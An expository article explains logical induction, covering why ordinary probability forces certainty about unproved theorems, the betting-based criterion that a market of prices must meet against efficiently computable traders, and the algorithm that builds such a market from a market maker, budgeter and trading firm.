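# Logical Induction and the Learning of Probabilities for Mathematical Sentences

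## Why ordinary probability does not fit unproved mathematics

Logical induction is a way of giving probabilities to mathematical sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and of revising those probabilities as proofs come in. A program that does this well enough to meet a standard borrowed from betting is called a logical inductor. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defined the standard and showed that a program can meet it. Its five authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. Statisticians and philosophers have known since at least 1950 that the usual laws of probability require certainty about any provable sentence, even before anyone has proved it, and several of them tried to find a way to allow doubt.

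Mathematical sentences are logically related, so a method that learns about one sentence should also learn something about those related to it. These relations matter most when one can prove that at least one of two sentences is true, but neither has a proof of its own. Their probabilities should then add up to at least 1, even if no proof ever settles either sentence.

### Coins and digits

An observer who knows exactly which algorithm a computer runs can still be unsure of its output, and Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. The input may depend on a coin toss she didn't see. This is empirical uncertainty, and she has to go and look, because no amount of thinking will tell her how the coin landed. Or the computer may work out whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is even or odd, and she hasn't done the calculation. She could settle this by reasoning alone, without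 observing anything more. This is logical uncertainty, which is doubt about what follows from things one already knows.

People often express logical uncertainty in numbers. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) gives the example of the 10^100th digit of π, which nobody has the computing power to find, and expects that most people will give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1/10. This is a little strange, because the digit isn't random and mathematicians have not even proved that the ten digits appear equally often in π in the long run. Similarly, the prime number theorem suggests a probability of about 1/ln N that a large number N is prime, before anyone has checked it for divisors. For a number near 10^100, that is roughly 1 in 230. Although the number is either prime or not, 1 in 230 is plainly a better answer than 1 in 2.

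### Sentences, theories and worlds

To see why the laws of probability forbid such answers, one needs some vocabulary from logic.

A *sentence* is a claim in a formal language, such as "1 + 1 = 2". A sentence can be false, like "7 is even", or hard to prove or disprove, like Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The letters φ and ψ stand for sentences. A *theory*, written Γ, is a consistent set of axioms that a computer can list. The usual example is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms govern the addition and multiplication of whole numbers.

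A sentence is *provable* if Γ proves it, as PA proves "2 + 2 = 4". It is *refutable* if Γ proves its negation, as with "2 + 2 = 5". If Γ does neither, the sentence is *independent*. Any claim about a particular digit of π is *decidable*, meaning provable or refutable, because a long enough calculation settles it and PA can reproduce every step. The standard example of an independent sentence comes from Kurt Gödel's work of the 1930s. This sentence, G, states in the language of arithmetic that PA is consistent, meaning that no proof from PA's axioms ends in "0 = 1". PA neither proves nor refutes G.

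A *disjunction* is an "or" sentence, φ ∨ ψ, which is true if at least one of the sentences it joins, called its disjuncts, is true. "The 87,653rd digit of π is even or it is odd" has a short proof that works without computing any digits. One of its disjuncts is also provable, but only by a much longer proof. "G or not G" has a one-line proof, but neither of its disjuncts has a proof. Someone who waited for a proof before forming a view about G would wait forever, even though she knows from the start that exactly one of G and not G is true.

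A *world* is an assignment of true or false to every sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues use the word more broadly than most logicians do, and include impossible worlds, such as one in which "2 + 2 = 5" is true. They include these because a reasoner with limited time cannot immediately tell which worlds are impossible and needs proofs to find out.

A *deductive process* supplies proved sentences as a computable list that grows from day to day. In the standard example, the list on day n holds every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest imagining a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a shared database. On a given day, a *plausible world* is one that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence on the list true. Early on, a plausible world may still make "2 + 2 = 5" true, but it can never make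 both that sentence and its negation true. As the list grows, more worlds are ruled out, and those that remain plausible every day are the worlds consistent with Γ.

### How coherence becomes omniscience

The logician Haim Gaifman worked out in 1964 what it means for probabilities on sentences to obey the laws of probability. An assignment P is *coherent* if it meets three conditions:

1. If Γ proves φ, then P(φ) = 1.
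2. If Γ refutes φ, then P(φ) = 0.
3. If Γ proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P(φ ∨ ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

The familiar rules of probability follow. Since φ and "not φ" exclude each other and their disjunction is a theorem, their probabilities add up to 1. If Γ proves that φ implies ψ, then φ and "not ψ" exclude each other, so P(φ) + P(not ψ) is the probability of "φ or not ψ", which cannot exceed 1. Since P(not ψ) = 1 − P(ψ), it follows that P(φ) ≤ P(ψ), meaning that a sentence is never more probable than one it implies.

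Garrabrant and colleagues use a digit of π to show the problem with that last rule. Let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", and suppose that it is true.

1. PA can reproduce the calculation of the digit, so φ is a theorem.
2. In logic, "A implies B" means no more than "B, or not A", and a disjunction follows from either of its disjuncts. So PA also proves "φ, or not 1 + 1 = 2", which is to say (1 + 1 = 2) ⇒ φ.
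3. A sentence is never more probable than what it implies, so P(1 + 1 = 2) ≤ P(φ).
4. P(1 + 1 = 2) is 1. Therefore P(φ) is 1.

If the digit is not a 7, the same argument applied to "not φ" gives P(φ) = 0, so P(φ) must be either 0 or 1. A reasoner who obeys the laws of probability must therefore be as sure of every theorem as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, no matter how hard the theorem is to prove or how little work she has done. Philosophers call this demand *logical omniscience*.

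The problem remains even if the first condition no longer gives probability 1 to every theorem. Suppose it covered only the most obvious truths, such as "1 + 1 = 2" and "φ or not φ". If φ is a theorem, Γ still proves that "1 + 1 = 2" and "not φ" are not both true, so by the third condition their probabilities add. Since "1 + 1 = 2" already has probability 1, "not φ" must have probability 0. The problem comes from the words "Γ proves", wherever they occur, because they cover proofs that nobody has found.

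Yuan explains the same result differently, using a theorem that he believes is Gaifman's. A model of a theory is a mathematical structure in which all the theory's axioms hold. An assignment that gives the axioms probability 1 is coherent exactly when there is some way of picking a model at random such that P(φ) is the chance that φ is true in the model picked. A theorem is true in every model, so its probability is 1. Only the independent sentences, which are true in some models and false in others, remain uncertain. So a coherent reasoner can be uncertain about G but not about the millionth digit of π, which is nearly the opposite of what mathematicians are uncertain about in practice.

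She can therefore learn nothing from a proof. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, leaves her probabilities unchanged when the evidence already had probability 1, and she gave every theorem probability 1 before anyone proved it.

Treating omniscience as an ideal that real people approach as best they can leads to bad advice. Hacking (2012), in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, a reprint of a 1967 paper, discusses the statistician Leonard Savage's complaint that someone who has to risk money on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation costs more than the prize. The usual defence of the laws of probability does not help either. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that anyone who breaks these laws will accept a set of bets on which she is bound to lose, called a Dutch book. But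 as Garrabrant and colleagues note, following the philosopher Ellery Eells, a bookie can make such a book merely by knowing a logical fact that the bettor doesn't, so she would have to know all of mathematics to be safe from every bookie.

The ordinary answer about π also breaks fewer rules of probability than the argument makes it seem. Exactly one of the ten sentences "the 10^100th digit of π is 0", "… is 1", and so on up to 9 is true. If each gets probability 1/10, the probabilities correctly add up to 1, and the probability that the digit is a 3 or a 7 is 2/10, which is also correct. The answer does violate the requirement to give the true sentence probability 1 and the other nine 0. But it gets the relations between the sentences right without settling any of them, and those relations seem the part of coherence most worth saving.

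### Good, Hacking and the time before the proof

In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950), the statistician I. J. Good considers the sentence "the millionth figure of π is a 7". Under his axioms, its probability is either 1 or 0. He thinks a probability of about 1/10 is natural, at least for betting, but admits that his theory, like most others, does not allow it.

His repair changes a single axiom. The original axiom required logically equivalent propositions to have the same probability. The replacement begins "If you have seen that E and F are equivalent", and only then requires the probabilities to match. As a result, a logical truth gets probability 1 when you have proved it, rather than from the outset, and a set of beliefs that leads to a contradiction becomes unreasonable only when the contradiction comes to light.

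Good thought this point mattered in practice. He observed that chess players and applied mathematicians constantly assume things because they are very likely true. For example, someone computing the limit of a sequence stops when three successive terms nearly agree, without a proof that the next thousand will stay close.

Hacking proposed a similar weakening. He tied the laws of probability to what a person knows, so that she must assign probability 1 to a logical truth only once she knows that it is a logical truth. He also looked for a matching, weaker form of the Dutch book argument. Garrabrant and colleagues consider his approach close to their own but find his methods ultimately unsatisfactory.

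Both proposals remove the absurdity. A person who has not calculated the millionth digit of π may now give probability 1/10 to its being a 7. But she may also give it 99/100. As long as she spreads the remaining 1/100 over the other nine digits, she breaks no law that she could know she is breaking. Suppose she has also calculated the first thousand digits and found that each of the ten digits appears about a hundred times. Anyone would take that as a reason to move towards 1/10. Yet the only proof that leads from the first thousand digits to the millionth is the calculation itself, and until she has done it, the relaxed laws do not connect the two.

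Garrabrant and colleagues point out that relaxing the laws until someone finds the proof leaves open what to believe before then, when a mathematician suspects a connection but cannot yet establish it, as is usual in mathematical work. They report that when Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, they felt tempted to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Zhang's theorem does not imply the conjecture, which leaves open how much their confidence should have changed.

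### Zero until proved

One could refuse to answer until a proof is found, giving every sentence probability 0, searching through all possible proofs one by one, and raising a sentence to 1 when its proof turns up. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) describe this rule in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* to show how little it takes to be right eventually. A simple program could follow it. Every theorem has a proof, so its probability reaches 1 after finitely many days and stays there, which is the best limit a theorem could have. All other sentences stay at 0.

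The rule is useless on every day before the limit. It assigns 0 to all ten sentences about the 10^100th digit of π, although one of them must be true, and keeps them at 0 until a proof comes up, which may take unimaginably long. The rule also does not improve with experience. Consider the sentences "1 + 1 is even", "1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even" and so on, each with two more ones than the last. After a few of them, a person notices that only the number of ones matters, and can then believe each new sentence as soon as she has counted them. The rule still assigns 0 to the thousandth sentence until its proof arrives, just as it did with the first.

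It also goes wrong about independent sentences, and no later proof corrects the error. If G is independent, the probability of "G or not G" rises to 1 almost at once, while the probabilities of G and "not G" both stay at 0 forever. Gaifman's third condition requires the probabilities of G and "not G" to add up to 1.

Requiring coherence in the limit, for independent sentences as well as theorems, would fix that but would still be too weak. Garrabrant and colleagues (2016) give the example of a program run on the input 7, and two claims, that it will output 0 and that it will output 1. A reasoner could be certain of both claims until the program finishes, then correct herself, and her probabilities would still be coherent in the limit. Under a useful standard, her certainty in both claims would count as an error while the program is still running, even though she would not be required to know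 the output.

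## Prices, traders and the criterion a logical inductor must meet

If a reasoner is certain that a program will output 0, and also certain that it will output 1, she would consider 1 dollar a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 dollar if the output is 0, and for another that pays 1 dollar if the output is 1. Someone who sold her both tickets would collect 2 dollars and owe her at most 1 dollar, without needing to know what the program does. Garrabrant and colleagues base their standard on bets like this one. An error counts against the reasoner if a bettor with limited time to think could keep making money from it forever.

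### From prices to orders

On each day n, the reasoner gives every sentence φ a price P_n(φ), a rational number between 0 and 1. This is the price in dollars of one share of φ, which is worth 1 dollar if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. She must buy or sell any number of shares at that price, so a price of 0.75 commits her to treating φ as 75% likely. A *market* is a computable sequence of these price lists, P_1, P_2, P_3 and so on. The reasoner is the other party to every trade, and nothing so far requires her prices to make sense.

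In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues of a day's order, the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents and Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents. A trader who knows some arithmetic and thinks the market is too confident about Goldbach buys 4 shares of the first sentence, sells 3 of the second and sells 1 of the third. He need not own the shares he sells, but he owes 1 dollar for each one if its sentence is true. He pays 4 × 0.90 = 3.60 dollars for the first sentence and immediately receives 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 dollars for the second and 0.98 dollars for the third, so he spends 2.47 dollars net.

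By the market's own prices, he has paid exactly what the order is worth. What it is really worth depends on the world. The second sentence is the negation of the first, so any world that obeys the rule for "not" gives them opposite truth values, and four cases remain:

| "1 + 1 = 2" | Goldbach's conjecture | Value of the shares | Value less the $2.47 outlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 4 − 1 = $3 | +$0.53 |
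| true | false | $4 | +$1.53 |
| false | true | −3 − 1 = −$4 | −$6.47 |
| false | false | −$3 | −$5.47 |

All four cases are plausible until the deductive process lists "1 + 1 = 2". After that, only the first two are plausible, and the trader is ahead by at least 53 cents whether or not anyone settles Goldbach's conjecture.

A *trading strategy* for day n is a rule that turns prices into an order like this one. It has the form

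T_n = ξ₁·(φ₁ − P_n(φ₁)) + … + ξ_k·(φ_k − P_n(φ_k)).

Each bracket represents buying one share of a sentence at the day's price, and ξ is the number of shares, negative for a sale. ξ may depend on all prices up to and including day n, but only through a formula that combines those prices and rational numbers using addition, multiplication, the maximum of two values, and 1/max(1, x). All such formulas are continuous, so a tiny change in the prices changes the order only slightly.

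Garrabrant and colleagues describe a strategy that compares the price of φ with the price of "not not φ", then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one. The number of shares it trades of each equals the price difference in dollars. If φ costs 40 cents and "not not φ" costs 50, it buys a tenth of a share of φ for 4 cents and sells a tenth of a share of "not not φ" for 5. The two holdings cancel in every plausible world, which leaves a profit of 1 cent. The strategy works without any information about what φ means.

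A *trader* is a sequence of strategies T_1, T_2, T_3 and so on, one for each day. It is *efficiently computable* if a program can output the strategy for day n in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

### Exploitation

For a world W, let W(φ) be 1 if φ is true in W and 0 if it is false. If a trader bought s_i(φ) shares of φ on day i, its *net worth* in W after n days is

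Σ_{i ≤ n} Σ_φ s_i(φ) · (W(φ) − P_i(φ)),

the present value of all its shares minus everything it paid for them. There is one such figure for each day n and each world plausible on that day. The trader *exploits* the market if these figures, taken all together, have a floor but no ceiling. A floor means that there is some sum, perhaps 100 dollars, by which the trader is never down on any day in any world still plausible on that day. No ceiling means that for every sum, however large, there is a day and a world plausible on that day in which the trader is up by more.

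The simplest case is a market that prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader who buys one share every day. Suppose the sentence appears on the list of theorems on day 10. By day 9 the trader has spent 4.50 dollars, and in some plausible worlds his nine shares are worthless. On day 10 those worlds drop out, and he has ten shares worth 10 dollars, for which he paid 5. From then on he gains 50 cents a day in every plausible world. He is up 500 dollars by day 1,000, and his gains keep growing without limit. He was never down by more than 4.50 dollars. If the proof arrives on day t instead, his risk is at most t/2 dollars. He doesn't need to know t, because his strategy is the same every day.

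Suppose the trader instead buys G, a sentence independent of Γ, every day for 50 cents. By day n he has gained n/2 dollars in the plausible worlds where G is true and lost n/2 dollars in those where it is false. Both kinds of world remain plausible forever, so his possible losses grow without limit and he does not exploit the market. Buying a sentence every day at a permanent price of 50 cents exploits the market only if the sentence is a theorem of Γ.

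A market meets the *logical induction criterion*, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A *logical inductor* is a market that meets the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor. They do this by giving an algorithm that searches each day for prices at which the traders together can gain almost nothing.

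*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, gives the same definition in terms of bounded risk and unbounded profit, and applies it to programs that play a game after reading each other's code. One of these programs, FairBot, takes into account only whether it has proved a certain statement within its budget. A price on "the opponent cooperates" would express confidence short of proof.

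*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) interprets the main result as a precise form of the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect the available information. In finance this is an empirical claim that may be false, but in logical induction it is a requirement, and Garrabrant and colleagues had to prove that a program can meet it.

### Why worlds and not payouts

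The definition of net worth includes no payouts. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* nevertheless describes a share, "roughly speaking", as a ticket that someone cashes when a proof arrives. Garrabrant and colleagues use the same picture but call it incomplete.

The difference matters when nobody will ever prove either G or "not G". Suppose the market always prices G at 20 cents and "not G" at 30 cents, and a trader buys one share of each every day. If shares paid only on proof, he would spend 50 cents a day and get nothing back. The market could keep these prices forever without being exploited, just as the rule that gives every sentence probability 0 until someone proves it can leave both sentences at 0 forever. But exactly one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so under the actual definition his pair of shares is worth 1 dollar as soon as he buys it. He gains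 50 cents a day with no risk, and so he exploits the market.

The trader profits from the relation between the sentences, without waiting for either to be settled. Under the same accounting, a trader can also profit from two underpriced sentences when Γ proves that at least one is true but proves neither. Prices on related sentences therefore have to adjust to each other, which allows a logical inductor to learn about several sentences together.

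The criterion judges net worth by all plausible worlds, not by the stricter standard of only those consistent with Γ. A program given the theorems of the first n days can check any finite part of a world for plausibility, but it cannot, in general, tell which worlds are consistent with Γ.

### A sentence about its own price

Peano arithmetic can describe any computer program, including the one that computes the market's prices. A standard technique of Gödel's therefore gives a sentence χ_n that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents. Any price the market gives χ_n that day is wrong by at least 50 cents, because a share is worth 1 dollar if the price is below 50 cents and nothing otherwise.

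A trader who buys one share of χ_n if its price is below 50 cents, and sells one share otherwise, would gain at least 50 cents at any price. At a price of 49 cents, for example, he would gain 51 cents. If he waited for the deductive process to settle each sentence before trading in a later one, he would never risk more than 50 cents and his gains would grow without limit. If such a trader were allowed, he would exploit every possible market, so no reasoner could meet the criterion.

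This is why the number of shares has to vary continuously with the prices. A trader can still approximate the strategy just described by buying one share at 49 cents or less, selling one share at 51 cents or more, and shifting steadily from buying to selling in between. But at exactly 50 cents his order is zero, so he makes nothing. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret continuity to mean that the trader can see the prices only to finite precision.

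They prove that a logical inductor's price for χ_n on day n converges to 50 cents as n grows. If the sentence says "below 80 cents" instead, the price converges to 80 cents. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) adds in its 2016 announcement that the prices fall above and below 50 cents so irregularly that no polynomial-time method can predict which side comes next. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a very precise brain scanner asking how likely you think it is that, at 10 o'clock tomorrow, you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. If you become sure that you will, you should become less sure, and if you become sure that you won't, you should become more sure that you will. Your probability therefore ends up so close to 80% that you can't tell which side of it the scanner will show.

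The sentence χ_n also shows why traders need a time limit. Continuity restricts how an order changes with the price, but a trader with enough time could avoid this restriction by running the market's program. If he found that the price of χ_n would be 49.9999 cents, he could place a fixed order for one share, which is continuous because it does not depend on the price. So for every computable market, some computable trader with time to compute the prices first can exploit it. A logical inductor must therefore spend more than polynomial time computing its prices, because otherwise a polynomial-time trader could compute them too and exploit it.

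It matters more that the traders' computing time is limited than what the limit is. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time because it is convenient for the proofs, and they say the method would work just as well with traders limited to linear time. The resulting prices would reflect fewer patterns and take less time to compute.

### What changes in the Dutch book argument

The bookmaker in Ramsey and de Finetti's argument has unlimited time to look for bets and needs to win only once. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 and the bettor prices this claim at 10 cents, the bookmaker can calculate the digit, buy a share and make 90 cents in every world consistent with the axioms. To be safe from him, she would have to price every theorem at 1 dollar.

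The logical induction criterion weakens this argument at several points. The bookmaker has to find his bets in polynomial time, and his winnings are measured only in worlds that are still plausible given the proofs so far. A single win is also no longer enough. A trader who makes 90 cents on one digit of π does not exploit the market, and neither does one who makes a million dollars and then stops.

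A trader needs a method that keeps working. If the claim "the nth digit of π is a 7" is offered on day n, a market that always priced it at 10 cents would fail the criterion, because algorithms can find the nth digit in time polynomial in n. MIRI's example instead uses the digit at position Ackermann(n, n), a function that grows so fast that even its fourth value is far too large to write out. If there is no quick way to guess these digits, a logical inductor learns to price the claims about them at 10 cents.

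The classical argument applies again in full in the limit. Suppose Γ proves that φ and ψ are not both true, but the price of "φ or ψ" settles more than some fixed amount ε below the sum of the prices of φ and ψ. A trader waits until some day s, when the prices have nearly settled and the list of theorems rules out both being true. He then buys a share of "φ or ψ" and sells a share each of φ and ψ every day, repeating de Finetti's set of bets. The payouts cancel in every plausible world and he keeps the difference in price, so by day n he has made at least ε(n − s) dollars. Garrabrant and colleagues use traders of this kind to prove that the limit probabilities P∞ satisfy all of Gaifman's conditions.

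Another way to relax the Dutch book argument is to measure how much the bookmaker can win rather than how hard it is for him to find the bets. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) traces this approach to Mark Schervish and colleagues, who in 2002 and 2003 scored a set of beliefs by the guaranteed loss it allows, scaled so that different sets of bets can be compared. Julia Staffel later developed the philosophical side. Under such a score, someone who prices a sentence at 49 cents and its negation at 50 is only slightly incoherent, and someone who prices them at 20 and 30 is much more so. The score applies to the beliefs a person holds at a given time, whereas the logical induction criterion applies to an infinite sequence of prices, which either passes or fails.

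### Is it a standard of rationality?

Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that people have wanted in a reasoner uncertain about mathematics. They designed logical inductors to have two of them, being computable and hard to exploit, and found that ten more followed. They take this as evidence that the criterion captures part of what good reasoning is. The evidence is fairly good, although some of the ten, such as coherence in the limit, are closely related to the Dutch book argument that inspired the criterion and so were likely to follow from it.

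One objection is that the criterion rules out no prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if someone changes its prices on finitely many days, so it could price every sentence at 1 dollar for the first million days and still meet the criterion. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) otherwise praises the theory, but criticizes it for giving no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task and no upper bound on what a limited reasoner can do.

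The criterion has to allow finite losses, because for any finite set of questions there is a very simple trader that happens to have the right answers written into its program. A reasoner who could never lose anything to any such trader would have to be omniscient. But this doesn't explain why there should be no limit on how large the losses are or how long they last, and Garrabrant and colleagues admit that their guarantees come with poor bounds on the speed of learning.

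More surprisingly, a market can fail by pricing sentences correctly too soon. Let the list on day n contain the theorems of PA with proofs of at most n characters. Take the false sentences "1 + 1 = 0", "1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 0" and so on, where the nth sentence has 2n ones, and suppose that a market prices all of them at 0 from the start. On each day n, a trader buys one share of the nth sentence at that price. Counting plus signs, the kth sentence is more than 4k characters long, so at least three quarters of the sentences he holds on day n are too long to appear anywhere in that day's list. There is therefore a plausible world in which all of those are true, and in that world he has gained at least 3n/4 dollars. He can't lose money in any world, since he paid nothing. Because his possible gains grow without limit, he exploits the market by the definition, even though it priced all these sentences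 correctly. A market that used the limit probabilities P∞ from the first day would fail in the same way.

All his profit is on paper, and each share becomes worthless when its sentence is refuted. The verdict is also defensible, because a judge who has only the list of proofs cannot distinguish knowledge from a lucky guess, and so has reason to object to complete certainty before the proof. The market can still approach the truth. If it prices the nth sentence at 1/n dollars on day n, the price goes to 0, but the trader's total spending, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, grows without limit, and his losses are no longer bounded. Still, anyone who can count knows at once that these sentences are false. The criterion fits a reasoner who has to learn everything from the list of theorems, but it is less convincing as an account of what it would be rational for someone who can count to believe.

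The criterion also doesn't account for the time and effort that thinking takes, which was Savage's original complaint. A person who wants to know about Goldbach's conjecture would like to concentrate on sentences relevant to it. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm has no obvious mechanism for doing this, and a market can meet the criterion while using almost all of its computation on sentences that nobody cares about.

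## How the algorithm sets each day's probabilities

To meet the criterion, a program must set prices that none of infinitely many traders can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues reduce this to the much easier problem of setting prices against one trader whose strategy the program can read beforehand. A *budgeter* first limits how much each efficiently computable trader can lose. The algorithm then merges these traders into one large trader, the *trading firm*, and a *market maker* chooses the day's prices so that the firm gains almost nothing.

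### The market maker

The market maker has the formula for a trader's strategy, so it can compute the trader's order at any price before setting one. Suppose a trader deals only in the sentence φ and buys 2(0.6 − p) shares at a price of p dollars. The trader buys 0.2 shares at 50 cents and sells 0.2 at 70 cents. At 60 cents it orders nothing, so it gains nothing whether φ is true or false, and 60 cents is the stable price.

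Some traders buy or sell at any price. A trader who always buys one share of φ will buy it even at 1 dollar, where he can't profit because a share is never worth more than that. A trader who always sells will sell even at a price of 0, where he receives nothing and may owe a dollar.

To show that suitable prices always exist, Garrabrant and colleagues use a rule that adjusts them. The rule raises each sentence's price by the number of shares the trader buys, or lowers it by the number he sells, but keeps it between 0 and 1. If the trader deals in k sentences, the possible prices form a k-dimensional cube. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous function from such a cube to itself leaves at least one point unmoved. The trader's orders vary continuously with prices, so the adjustment does too, and it must leave at least one list of prices unchanged. If the trader buys a sentence at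 those prices, its price must already be 1, because otherwise his order would have raised it. If he sells, its price must already be 0. Either way, his trades that day make no profit in any world.

The proof needs continuity at this step. If a trader's order jumped at 50 cents from buying one share to selling one, it would push every price below 50 cents up to 1 dollar and every other price down to 0, so no price would stay the same.

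Brouwer's theorem doesn't give a method for finding the fixed point, and repeating the adjustment may not reach it. With the first trader, the adjustment moves a price of 50 cents to 70, then back to 50, and so on forever. The market maker therefore searches through all finite lists of sentences with rational prices, and stops at the first list for which the trader's order on day n gains at most 2^(−n) dollars in every world. An exact fixed point might involve irrational prices, but rational prices close enough to it will pass the test. Although there are infinitely many worlds, only the truth values of the k sentences in the order matter, so the market maker needs to check at most 2^k cases.

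On day 1 the market maker limits the trader's possible gain to 50 cents. If the trader buys 2(0.6 − p) shares at price p, the market maker could set any price from about 27 to 88 cents. By day 10 the limit is less than a tenth of a cent, and the price has to be between about 59.9 and 60.1 cents. The daily limits of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1 dollar, so the trader never makes more than that in total.

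The limit of 1 dollar holds in every world, even one that makes both φ and "not φ" true. The market maker doesn't use logic or the list of theorems, so relations between sentences affect its prices only through the traders' orders. Suppose a trader bets that at least one of φ and ψ is true, and their prices are p and q dollars. When p + q is less than 1, it buys 1 − p − q shares of each, and otherwise it doesn't trade. At 30 and 40 cents it would buy 0.3 shares of each, so these prices are not stable. Any prices that add up to at least 1 dollar are stable, such as 50 and 50 cents or 90 and 30. The market maker therefore has to choose the two prices together, even though it has no proof of "φ or ψ" and no information about what either sentence means.

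### The budgeter

The market maker can deal with any single trader, but adding up the orders of many traders and treating the sum as one trader doesn't protect the market from each of them, because one trader's losses can hide another's gains. Suppose φ is a theorem, and one trader buys a share of it every day while another sells one. Their orders cancel, so the market maker can set any price. It could leave φ at 50 cents forever, which would let the buyer exploit the market.

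To prevent this, the budgeter gives each trader a fixed sum to lose. Before each trade, it calculates how much the trader would have left in every plausible world and how much the new order could lose there. If the order could lose more than the trader has left in even one plausible world, the budgeter scales the whole order down until the trader can cover the loss in all of them.

Suppose a trader has a budget of 2 dollars and buys 3 shares of φ at 50 cents on day 1, for 1.50 dollars. If φ is false, he has 50 cents left. On day 2 he wants 4 more shares at 25 cents, on which he would lose 1 dollar if φ is false. This is twice what he would have left, so the budgeter halves the order to 2 shares. If the list of theorems had included φ by day 2, φ would have been true in every plausible world, and he could have bought all 4.

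The scaling factor is a continuous formula in the day's prices. The budgeter can therefore apply it before those prices are set, and the market maker can still find suitable prices for the scaled strategy.

From day 3 on, the budgeter cancels all of this trader's orders, because its original orders would lose 2.50 dollars if φ is false and its budget is only 2 dollars. Once the loss from a trader's original orders reaches its budget in some plausible world, the budgeter blocks it permanently. The block stays in place here even if a proof of φ arrives on day 4. With a budget of 3 dollars, the trader could have made both trades in full, and its budget would have lasted until the proof arrived.

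Nobody can tell in advance how large a budget a good trader will need, so Garrabrant and colleagues use a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget. No copy can ever have a net loss greater than its budget in a plausible world. If the original trader's possible losses are limited, any copy with a large enough budget makes exactly the same trades as the original.

### The trading firm

The firm needs a list of all efficiently computable traders, but no program can determine in every case whether another program runs in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues get around this by pairing every program with every polynomial that has whole-number coefficients. On day n, each pair's program runs for only as many steps as its polynomial allows. If the program produces a valid strategy in that time, the firm uses that strategy. Otherwise, the trader places no orders that day. The resulting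 list contains only efficient traders and includes each of them at least once.

The firm admits the first trader on the list on day 1, the second on day 2, and so on. It multiplies the orders of trader k's copy with budget b by 2^(−k−b). For example, the copy of trader 1 with a budget of 1 dollar has a weight of 1/4, and the copy of trader 3 with a budget of 4 dollars has a weight of 1/128. The weights add up to 1. The budgets multiplied by their weights add up to 2 dollars, so the firm can never be down by more than 2 dollars in a plausible world.

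The firm includes infinitely many copies of each trader, each with a different budget, but it can still compute its order in finite time. By day n, trader k has placed only finitely many orders, and the program can compute an upper bound on its possible losses. Copies with budgets above that bound all trade alike, so the firm can treat them as one copy with their combined weight.

On each day the program takes the earlier prices and the current list of theorems and works out the firm's strategy. The market maker then finds prices for that strategy. The argument that no efficiently computable trader can exploit these prices goes as follows:

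1. Suppose that trader k exploits them. It joins the firm only on day k, but missing a fixed number of days changes its net worth by a limited amount, so it would exploit them anyway.
2. Its possible losses have a floor. Let b be a whole number of dollars greater than the most it is ever down. The budgeter never interferes with its copy with budget b.
3. The firm trades with 2^(−k−b) times that copy's orders, and all the other copies together can cost the firm at most 2 dollars. The firm's net worth is therefore at least 2^(−k−b) times the copy's net worth, minus 2 dollars.
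4. Since the copy's possible gains have no ceiling, neither do the firm's.
5. But the market maker keeps the firm's total gain to at most 1 dollar in every world. So no such trader exists.

The same program can take theorems of Peano arithmetic or of set theory, since nothing in it is specific to numbers.

The argument also limits how much a trader can win. The copy's net worth times 2^(−k−b), minus 2 dollars, can't be more than 1 dollar, so the copy can gain at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For the tenth trader on the list with a budget of 5 dollars, this is 98,304 dollars. For the hundredth trader with the same budget, it is more than 10^32 dollars. If the list goes through programs in order of length, a program of 100 bits comes after about 10^30 shorter ones, and the limit on its winnings has more than 10^29 digits. Limits this large are hardly reassuring, but they are enough for the proof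 because the criterion requires only that a limit exist.

### What happens to a price when a proof arrives

Each day the program produces a finite list of sentences with a rational probability for each, which Garrabrant and colleagues call a *belief state*. It can give a positive probability only to sentences that the firm's strategy for that day trades in, and all other sentences get 0. In the first days almost every theorem gets 0, so a probability of 0 may mean only that no trader in the firm deals in the sentence yet.

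New theorems affect the prices through the budgeter, which uses them to determine which worlds are still plausible. Suppose only two traders deal in φ and their orders carry equal weight. At price p, the buyer orders 1 − p shares and the seller sells p shares. If the market maker always picks the price at which their orders cancel, φ starts at 50 cents. Each day the buyer buys half a share from the seller for 25 cents, and one of them will turn out to have lost 25 cents.

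The list of theorems includes φ from day 3. Neither trader looks at the list, so both keep trading as before, and the price stays the same for now. But φ is true in every remaining plausible world, and in those worlds the seller is losing 25 cents a day. By the end of day 4 he is down 1 dollar, so the budgeter shuts down his copy with a 1-dollar budget, which carried half of his weight. All the buyer's copies are still trading, since a buyer of φ can no longer lose money in any plausible world. On day 5 the buy and sell orders cancel at a price of 2/3.

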